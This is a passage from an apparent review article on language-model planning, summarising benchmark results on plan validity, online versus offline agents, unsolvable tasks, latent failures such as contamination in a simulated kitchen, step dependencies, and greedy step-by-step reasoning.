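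In 2025, Armony and colleagues tested models including Qwen-Coder on tasks where a planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could be executed, and 21.9% of the plans reached the goal.

PlanBench's tasks are small by the standards of planning research. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. At least one newer model has come close to a perfect score. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four PlanBench datasets, two of them with scrambled names. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.7%. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than in the paper's planner-assisted system.

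### Competition-sized tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They wanted tasks that no model could have memorised and that would challenge dedicated planning software. The domains include stacking blocks (Blocksworld), running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and plans can exceed 1,000 steps.

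Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task, and VAL checked its answer. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names (of 360) |
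|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's strongest model at the time of the tests but no longer is, solved more tasks than any of the planners. Like the models in the early PlanBench studies, GPT-4.1 solved a few tasks with the original names and none once the names were scrambled. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions to scrambling, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245.

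Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner, comes from two domains, both with repetitive plans. Gemini solved 44 sandwich tasks to the planner's 23. In Spanner, where the tasks involve collecting tools and tightening nuts, it solved all 45 to the planner's 30. Across the other six domains, the planner solved 181 tasks to Gemini's 156, including 31 to 16 in the domain about planetary rovers. The two have different strengths, so it is fairer to call them comparable overall than to call Gemini better.

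The best models can now produce long, valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for a lift task. But the models need far more computing power than the planners. A planner typically finishes within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

A model can sometimes recognize a planning domain even when its names are scrambled. The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and saw it infer, for example, that a task was Sokoban because it involved a grid and objects that could only be pushed. Gemini consistently recognized Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages) and Floortile (painting floors), but never the other four domains. In the domains it recognized, it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training.

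With scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recognition explained the model's success, its scores should have held up better in the recognised domains, so the figures give no sign that its ability comes down to recognising old problems. The comparison is rough, because the domains differ in difficulty and, with one attempt per task, luck may have affected the results. In Transport, the model even solved four more tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. Scrambling did make the tasks more laborious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to reason about them, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536.

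### Planning first or acting step by step

All of these tests were offline, but agents often have to look up what they need and commit to one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two settings using the same models and tasks.

The researchers wrote 50 tasks in five domains: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms), Logistics (trucks and an aeroplane), web servers, and hospital beds. Forty were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions. A PDDL file defined each task, but the models saw only an English description. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All are old, and none was trained for long reasoning. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models.

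In the offline condition, a model read the full description and returned a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". The researchers ran 1,200 attempts across six prompting strategies. In the online condition, an agent had nine tools. Seven gave information (such as the list of actions or the current state), one carried out an action, and one submitted the result. The researchers ran another 600 attempts across three agent designs. If the agent misspelt an action, it lost only a turn, but if it tried an action whose preconditions did not hold, the run ended.

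| Model | Best offline result (% of solvable tasks) | Best online result (% of solvable tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 |

The estimates are imprecise because only 40 tasks were solvable. The 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 65% to 90% offline and from 25% to 55% online. The choice of prompt mattered less than the choice of model. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its offline score from 57.5% to 77.5%, but neither this gain nor any other was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct question and lowered success for three of the four models.

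Most failures came from impossible actions. Depending on the strategy, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained one. Plans that ran to the end and missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. Online, an impossible action ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can match any offline planner by describing an agent that copies it:

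1. The agent makes four calls, for the task overview, the objects, the actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline description.
2. It runs the offline planner on that information in its own reasoning, which uses up no calls.
3. If the planner returns a plan, the agent carries out the steps in order and submits. The starting state is the same and every action has a certain effect, so each step is possible online exactly when the validator would accept it offline.
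4. If the planner returns "unsolvable", the agent submits that answer.

An agent that copies the offline planner's answer scores at least as well as that planner, because the copy is right whenever the original is, and a wrong offline answer scores zero, the lowest possible score. The only other requirement is enough calls for the four look-ups, the plan and the submission. The researchers allowed 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was greater. For the longest task, an agent following the shortest plan would use 68 of its 189 calls.

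The proof shows that a good enough agent exists, but it doesn't show that a given model will behave like one. It rules out the environment as the cause of the gap, so the cause must be how the agent design presented the task to the model, or what the agent looked up and when it committed to a course of action.

The agents seldom checked the current state before acting, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. They had queried the state since their previous action for only 7.3% of the actions they took. In 58% of the runs that included any action, the agent never queried the state.

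Agents sometimes needed only one check. GPT-4o, for example, solved the server task online by checking the state once and then taking four correct actions in a row. Offline planners did better than online agents even though they cannot check the state, so missing checks cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the online agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, and based those actions on beliefs about the state that they rarely tested. The results are consistent with this, but no experiment isolated it. One way to do so would be to make the same agents write out a full plan before their first action.

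One impossible action ruined an attempt in both the online and offline conditions, so this rule does not explain the gap between them. But it matters when applying the results elsewhere, because ordinary software usually returns an error message and lets the agent try again. The researchers acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would favour online agents, so 40% probably understates what GPT-4o could do where retries are allowed.

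### Recognising that no plan exists

The other ten tasks had no solution. The researchers made them by slightly changing solvable tasks, such as by removing the only truck in the city where a parcel had to go, or by asking for a tower of blocks that would have to loop back on itself. The right response was to declare the task unsolvable, and the instructions explained how to do this.

The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). This figure overstates their ability, because 13 of the 22 correct offline answers came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick anything up. The best configurations recognised four of the ten unsolvable tasks. The models rarely judged any goal unreachable, and they did so wrongly only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Online, about nine in ten failures on unsolvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

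OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained for reasoning, did better but still recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, according to an earlier study that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite.

Corrêa's team did not test whether models can tell when a goal is unreachable, since a model could score only by producing a valid plan. A model could become very good at finding plans and still be poor at telling when none exists, because a single valid plan proves that a goal can be reached, while proving that it can't requires ruling out every possible plan.

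### Two planning abilities?

A benchmark that breaks planning into parts offers some evidence that these are different abilities. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,040 questions from 13 planning domains, divided equally among eight kinds. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to small open models and looked for patterns in which answers were right. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), Qwen3.8 (27 billion), three sizes of Gemma 4 (up to 12 billion) and two sizes of Granite 3.3 (2 and 8 billion).

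Their method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty b for each question. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Huang and colleagues treated each combination of a model and a prompting method as a test-taker, and asked whether one ability was enough to explain the answers or several were needed. They also compared two ways of combining abilities. In the first, the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In the second, each ability has its own probability of success, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a right answer.

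Suppose a model's first ability exceeds what a question requires by 3, and its second falls short by 3. If we add the abilities, the surplus cancels the shortfall and the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. If we instead multiply the probabilities of success for each ability, the chance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

A statistical model that multiplies two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The researchers call these abilities *operational reasoning*, which is judging what is possible now and what an action changes, and *structural enumeration*, which is judging what can be reached at all.

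| What the model has to do | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | operational |
| List everything that an action changes | operational |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | operational |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | operational, but only slightly |
| Name a fact that can never become true | structural |
| Name an action that can never become possible | structural |
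| Name a fact that every successful plan must pass through | structural |
| Remove needless steps from a plan | neither |

Operational ability rose steeply with model size and longer reasoning, while structural ability barely changed. In a regression, the coefficient for log model size was 4.34 for operational ability and 0.07 for structural ability. Reasoning before answering raised operational ability by 1.81 and lowered structural ability by 0.39. Letting the model keep notes in files while it searched did not raise structural ability either.

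The researchers then tested ways to help Qwen3.5-27B with the questions about facts that can never become true. It got 56.9% right with ordinary reasoning and 70.0% when given a complete list of reachable facts computed by another program. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it got only 35.4%, mostly because its programs described or searched the problem incorrectly. The model was apparently better at using the results of an exhaustive search than at conducting one.

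This account has some weaknesses. Assuming two abilities rather than one improves predictions of held-out answers only slightly, from 84.7% to 86.1% correct. The complete list clearly helped on only one of the three structural tasks. The score fell from 53.8% to 52.3% on facts that must hold at some point in every plan, and rose only from 6.9% to 10.0% on actions that can never become possible. Scores close to zero also make differences between models hard to detect.

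Among the larger models tested by Kokel and colleagues, o1-preview scored 66% on questions about unreachable facts, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 32%. On questions about facts that every plan must pass through, they scored 56% and 29%. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, but the comparison suggests that structural ability can improve. Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models and accept that larger ones may behave differently. Their finding is best read as a limit on small open models, and whether it applies to other models is unknown.

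### Can models tell which steps a plan needs?

The questions in the last row of the table bear directly on causal soundness. The model receives a valid plan with unnecessary actions and must remove one action, or two consecutive ones, without breaking the plan. In one example, a ferry has to carry two cars from one shore to the other. The 13-step plan includes a needless trip across and back, and it ends by loading a delivered car and unloading it again. An answer is marked correct if it only removes actions from the original plan and the shortened plan still reaches the goal.

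Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Their scores on this task include:

| Model | Correctly simplified plans |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% |
| o1-preview | 46% |
| o1-mini | 44% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 14% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 5% |

Oddly, the models trained for reasoning did worse than DeepSeek V3, which was not. The test conditions may explain part of this. The researchers limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the two GPT OSS models, and a model that reasons at length can use that up before it has written out the plan. Huang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens or more, and among the small models they tested, removing needless steps was the easiest of the eight tasks. The marking was also strict. Llama sometimes wrote a shorter valid plan but got no credit because it was not a cut-down version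 of the original.

These questions cover only a small part of what it means for a step to be needed. Every plan in the set contains something removable, so the questions don't test whether a model can identify a plan with no unneeded steps. Steps that can be removed only together, like the truck's extra journeys in the parcel example, count only if they are two consecutive steps.

In another task, the model must identify the first impossible action in a plan, as VAL does. o1-mini scored 78%, GPT-4o 62% and o1-preview 26%. Of o1-preview's wrong answers, 86% were off by exactly one position, some too early and some too late, so some of these errors may be counting mistakes. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% in Huang and colleagues' tests when it was allowed to reason.

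### Why the results differ

A reader could take these studies as evidence that models rival the best planners, or that they fail most tasks when they have to act. They tested different things, so both can be true:

| Study | Models | Task description | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | PDDL | a complete plan |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions | English | a complete plan, or one action at a time |
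| Huang and colleagues | open models of up to 27 billion parameters | English | answers to eight kinds of question |
| Kokel and colleagues | 15 models from 2025 or earlier | mostly English | answers to eight kinds of question |

The choice of model probably matters most. In one study that gave both models the same tasks and prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4o is closer to GPT-4.1 than to GPT-5, and its 77.5% looks respectable only because its tasks were much shorter than those from the planning competition.

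Notation has a smaller effect. Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the same questions in English, in PDDL (a formal planning language) and in both. It averaged 39% in English, 44% in PDDL and 47% with both. On removing needless steps, it scored 65% in English and 74% in PDDL. A formal description leaves less room for misreading, but most real instructions to agents don't include one.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tested a stronger reasoning model acting step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team found that three of their four models lost about half of their success when they had to act this way, and the fourth lost more. A stronger reasoning model might write a complete plan before its first action, which is all that the proof requires, or it might still check too little. The high scores on complete plans don't establish which it would do.

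### What a valid plan leaves untested

In all these tests, the model had access to the same description of the world as the validator. Each action's preconditions and effects were in the prompt or available through a tool call, and they were true by construction. The tests therefore measure how well a model reasons from causal knowledge it is given. An agent trying to fix a slow web page has no list of what each action does. It has to find out whether adding a database index would help, and these benchmarks don't measure how well it does that.

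A valid plan can still contain unnecessary steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and built the required stacks from scratch. If block A was already in its proper place on block B, the plan might use four steps to take it off, put it down, pick it up and put it back. VAL accepts such a plan. A plan of the shortest possible length cannot contain a removable step. In the offline tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 83% of the successful plans were that short, so at least that share had no useless steps. An action can also do damage that breaks no later precondition, and a validator will miss it unless the goal includes what was damaged.

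A validator also doesn't check the model's reasons for a plan. VAL accepts a valid plan for a scrambled Sokoban task whether the model worked through the stated rules or used a known Sokoban technique. Similarly, the online tests don't check whether an agent had evidence for its actions. An agent that switches off a server without checking or working out its load passes if the load happens to be zero.

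## Do models foresee what each step does to later steps?

Some harmful steps pass every precondition check. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from cooking. A robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, chops salad vegetables on the same unwashed board and serves the meal. Every step is possible when the robot takes it, but the salad may make someone ill.

### How a possible step can spoil the goal

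Slicing the chicken leaves bacteria on the board, an effect the recipe doesn't mention. Chopping vegetables on that board then passes the bacteria to them. If "the board is clean" were a precondition of chopping vegetables, slicing the chicken would threaten a causal link, and a planner would chop the vegetables first or wash the board in between. But a typical description of chopping requires only a knife, a board and something to chop, so there is no such link, and the goal, "dinner is served", doesn't mention bacteria either.

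Lu and colleagues call this a *latent failure*, a term from safety engineering for an error that blocks no later action but silently spoils the result. A latent failure is *irreversible* if no later action can fix the result. A robot can add forgotten salt to a soup later, but it can't rid a salad of bacteria without cooking the vegetables, and then the dish would no longer be a salad. The robot could throw the vegetables away and start again, but only if it noticed the problem, and no error message would alert it.

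Bacteria on a board are an indirect effect, which researchers who study reasoning about actions call a *ramification*. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out such effects in eight planning domains. One of its rules is that a block is clear if no other block is on top of it, so moving one block can change whether another is clear, even though the description of the move doesn't list that change. On questions with such rules, GPT-4o got nothing right and o1-preview scored 18.4%. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The tested models had the rules in their prompt, which gave them an advantage over the cook, who isn't told how bacteria spread.

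### A simulated kitchen

To detect latent failures automatically, Lu and colleagues built SIMMER, a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects drawn from recipes on the websites wikiHow and Instructables. Its actions have preconditions and effects, as in PDDL, and its objects have properties, states and locations. An egg, for example, starts out raw, whole and dirty in the fridge. The benchmark has 100 cooking tasks, from yoghurt toast to red velvet cupcakes, with an average of 26.6 actions each. A model reads the full description of the kitchen and writes a complete plan, which a program checks in two phases:

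1. *Execution.* The program goes through the plan one action at a time and records each violated precondition as an immediate failure. It also updates the state of the kitchen, including silent changes such as bacteria moving from meat to a board and from the board to other food. A violation does not end the run.
2. *Audit.* After the last action, the program searches the final state for food that is contaminated, undercooked or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on. It records these as latent failures.

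Six models took the test in March 2026. With 100 tasks, each figure is both a number of plans and a percentage:

| Model | No failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
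| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |

The table shows that at most 17% of a model's plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure. Half the plans from GPT-5.4 (13 of 26) and Gemini 3 Flash (17 of 34) that had no immediate failure, and so would pass an ordinary precondition check, still had a latent one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with latent failures in 4 of 15 such plans.

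Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures into three types. The most common was *state propagation*, in which the model fails to track a condition that spreads by contact, as on the cutting board. In *implicit precondition ignorance*, the model skips a step that common sense requires but recipes seldom mention, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. In *post-goal neglect*, the model omits a step needed once the food is ready, such as turning off the oven. Some failures can be corrected later, as with the oven, but about half of the latent failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were irreversible, as were more than 80% of those by each of the other models.

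### Why feedback doesn't help

An agent that acts one step at a time might be expected to do better, since it can see what its actions do. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two such designs, ReAct and Inner Monologue, with the simulator reporting the state after each step:

| GPT-5.4's method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
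| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Feedback almost eliminated the immediate failures because the simulator rejects an impossible action and the agent can then try something else. The simulator doesn't reject an action that causes contamination, so the agent carries on. That explains why latent failures didn't fall, but not why they nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent takes extra actions when it replans, and that each one is another chance to spread contamination or leave something on. Counting latent failures per action would test this explanation.

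Latent failures also occur in office-style tasks. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look up information and fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. In 393 (37%) of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid still held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as successfully saved. The confirmation meant only that the value had been saved, but an agent could easily take it to mean that the value was right.

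Pakhomov and colleagues also tested how well a model recovers from such an error. They stopped 319 runs after a wrong entry, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each one, and measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries ended up right. The share was 51% when an uninformative note was added to the history, and 66% when the note identified the mistake and gave the correct value. With the unedited history it was 50%, but it fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. A latent failure is thus harder to repair when the history shows no mistake.

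### Predicting the effects of each action

If feedback comes too late or not at all, the agent has to anticipate the damage. Lu and colleagues wrote a prompt for this, which they call *counterfactual foresight simulation*. It tells the model to do the following before committing to each step:

- work out where the agent is, what it is holding, and which containers are open and which appliances are on;
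- check the action's preconditions;
- predict what the action will change and whether the next intended action will still be possible;
- look for hidden hazards, such as cutting vegetables on a board that has held raw meat.

The model revises the step if any check fails, and at the end it checks that every object is in a safe state. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, and its latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan. In one task, its original plan called for handling raw bacon and then touching the bread with unwashed hands. The new plan put the bread step first and added a step to turn off the stove, which the original had left on.

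Lu and colleagues then separated the prompt into its two main parts, tracking the state and checking for hazards:

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Only the state tracking | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Only the safety checks | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

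Tracking the state prevented impossible actions but did not reduce latent failures overall. A model can correctly track which board the chicken was on and still not identify that as a problem. The safety checks halved the latent failures, and adding state tracking reduced them further, presumably because applying the warning requires tracking where the chicken has been.

The jump from 13% to 54% overstates the prompt's effect. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the original prompt and at high effort with the new one, and Claude Opus 4.6 also gained extended reasoning. The other four models kept the same settings, so they provide a fairer comparison. Their share of plans with a latent failure fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4. The number of error-free plans rose from 1 to 26 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 17 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash, but didn't rise for Llama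 or Qwen. The share of plans with an irreversible failure fell from 36% to 30% for DeepSeek and barely changed for the other three.

The prompt also mentions several of the hazards that the simulator penalises, including dirty cutting boards, unwashed hands and uncooked eggs, so it tests the effect of a reminder at least as much as the effect of prediction. Results from a simpler method, *Self-Refine*, support this reading. The model writes a whole plan and then revises it once, using a checklist that covers food safety and appliances. This reduced the number of GPT-5.4's plans with a latent failure from 56 to 14, compared with 17 under the foresight prompt. For latent failures, the list of hazards may therefore matter more than when the model consults it. The foresight prompt was much better at preventing immediate failures (0.47 per plan, against 1.22 with *Self-Refine*).

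### Would a person have written the step down?

One objection to SIMMER is that it penalises models for leaving out steps that any cook would take for granted. Recipes don't include washing your hands after touching chicken or turning off the stove, and the original prompt didn't mention hygiene. Perhaps GPT-5.4 had learned that the board needed washing but left the step out, as a recipe writer would. The large effect of a reminder fits this explanation, since a model can't apply a rule it hasn't learned. Some of the simulator's rules are also stricter than ordinary practice. For example, it requires eggs to be washed before they are cracked, which plenty of people never do. Lu and colleagues didn't ask people to write plans under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many cooks would pass.

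The plans were for a robot that does only what they list, which weakens the objection. A plan that includes opening the fridge and picking up a knife should also include washing the board, rather than leave it to common sense. Some of the failures also aren't omissions. Handling the bacon before the bread is a mistake in the order of steps, and the corrected plan needed no extra washing at that point. The wrong values in the grid tasks don't depend on unstated customs either.

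Better evidence comes from tasks that mention the danger and offer a safe alternative. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,279 such tasks for robots in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer. The benchmark treats the danger as a conditional effect, so putting the knife on the table counts as harmful only if a child is nearby. The model receives the facts about the child but not this rule. The validator accepts any safe plan that achieves the goal, even one with unnecessary steps.

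On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest of the 23 models, and even so only 81% of its workable plans avoided the danger. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 48%. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's rate of safe success was close to a product:

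safe success ≈ (share of plans that work) × (share of plans that avoid the danger).

Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the first share by 26.8 percentage points and the second by only 4.5. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. The more steps a safe plan needed beyond those in the dangerous one, the harder the task was to do safely, although it was no harder to complete.

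These results suggest that latent failures also occur outside SIMMER's kitchen, but the results still depend on someone's opinion of what is dangerous. One task treats pouring cleaning fluid onto a rag as riskier than spraying it directly onto a television, and many people would say the opposite. SIMMER's exact percentages deserve the same caution, especially for steps that models merely left out. Both benchmarks support the broader finding that a model can be excellent at making plans work and much worse at identifying their side effects.

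### Do models know what a step is for?

Another way to test foresight is to give a model a finished plan and ask how its steps depend on each other. This avoids the problem of unstated steps, since the model doesn't have to write the plan. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,840 questions of the form "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" about 57 recipes in which annotators had marked the dependencies. In a recipe for shortcakes, the dough has to go on the baking tray before the cakes can cool on a rack, but the cook can beat the cream before or after adding sugar to the dough. Half of the questions concern dependent steps and half independent ones.

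Lal and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. Among models that gave only an answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.60. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.73 when it also explained its answers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

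When GPT-4o answered without explanation, it recognised 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. Lal and colleagues suspect that models treated a later step as dependent on an earlier one simply because it came later. A model that does this can't tell which steps a plan could omit. Of the 50 GPT-4o mistakes the researchers examined, 40% involved a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. For instance, GPT-4o answered that cooling the shortcakes didn't depend on mixing the flour, although without the mixing there would be nothing to cool. The cutting board example is similar, because the chicken reaches the salad only through the board.

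Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, put harder questions of this kind to newer models. Their benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, has 1,200 questions in 12 tasks, based on videos that mostly show everyday or factory work from the worker's point of view. One task asks why a step is necessary for the overall goal. Another asks how the result of one step makes a later step possible. In one video, someone takes the lid off a container and later washes it, and the right answer is that removing the lid lets the sponge and water reach the inside. Six tasks are multiple choice with four options. For the other six, GPT-5.6 Sol grades written answers against a rubric. The scores below are out of 100:

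| Model | Why a step is needed | How one step enables another | Repairing a flawed plan | What happens if a condition fails | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 36.2 | 25.4 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Causal Planner | 43.8 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 46.5 | 45.3 |

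Experts scored 87.0 overall. GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model. The researchers trained Causal Planner, a small model, on a million examples from the same annotation process, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with the style of question. On three outside benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.8 and Causal Planner 57.4.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 43.0 on why a step is needed depends partly on how well it sees what happens in the video. Without the visual information, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1, so the benchmark tests vision and causal reasoning together and can't show which one caused a model's errors. The experts' score of 87.0 is also a generous standard for comparison, because they belonged to the team that had developed the tasks and rubrics. The comparison between models is on equal terms, and the score on why a step is needed rose from 27.6 for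 GPT-4o to 43.0 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Is step-by-step reasoning short-sighted?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a general explanation for failures of foresight. They argue that a model that reasons step by step follows a *greedy policy*, which means that it picks whichever action looks best now. In symbols, the agent in state s chooses

π(s) = the action a with the highest score û(s, a),

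where û measures how promising the action looks at that point and need not reflect what happens later. Wang and colleagues prove three results about such policies:

- For any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, there is a world in which following the rule earns nothing, although a different choice would have earned as much as one likes. To see why, suppose the preferred action leads to a dead end and the other leads to the reward.
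- Keeping several partial plans instead of one, a method called *beam search*, doesn't remove the problem. If the agent keeps the five most promising options, a world with five attractive dead ends will crowd out the one dull action that leads to the goal.
- In some worlds, an agent that simulates even one step ahead finds the best plan, while every agent that relies only on immediate scores earns nothing.

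The proofs show that, in the worst case, no immediate score is safe in every world. They do not show that language models score actions badly in the worlds where people use them. A score that already accounts for later consequences can work well, and looking only one step ahead also fails if the reward is further away. Experiments are needed to determine whether models are short-sighted in practice.

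Wang and colleagues ran theirs mostly on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. They built traps, which were links that looked relevant but led away from the answer, and compared ways of choosing the next link:

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
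| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates several possible futures, three steps long by default, and has a language model compare them. It uses the results to revise its estimate of each first action, takes only the best one, and then plans again from the new state. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. The first step mattered a great deal. When the researchers forced every method to start correctly, the differences between methods disappeared, and when they forced every method into a trap, all failed.

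This is good evidence that choosing the best-looking step is a poor method, but weaker evidence that models that reason at length choose steps this way. The database tests used only Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of which was trained to reason at length. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without explicit search. Training can apparently teach a model to consider consequences within its own reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues obtained valid plans of several hundred steps from newer models, which also suggests that these models consider later steps, since a planner that ignored them would be unlikely to produce such plans.

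Lookahead alone would not prevent the contaminated salad, either. FLARE uses a language model to judge the futures it simulates, and a judge that doesn't account for bacteria would accept a future with a contaminated cutting board. Similarly, in SIMMER, GPT-5.4 made as many latent failures as before when it tracked the state of the kitchen without any safety checks. To avoid these failures, an agent has to predict the state its actions will lead to and recognise what is wrong with it.

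## Do agents have evidence for the causal claims they act on?

Much of the work people now give agents, such as identifying an unknown chemical or finding out why a bank's website went down, has no formal model like those behind the validator and the simulated kitchen. For these tasks, anyone judging the agent's causal claims has to look for evidence in the trace.

### False, untested, or kept against the evidence

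An agent can make a false causal claim, act on a claim without testing it, or keep a claim after seeing evidence against it. Published traces contain an example of each.

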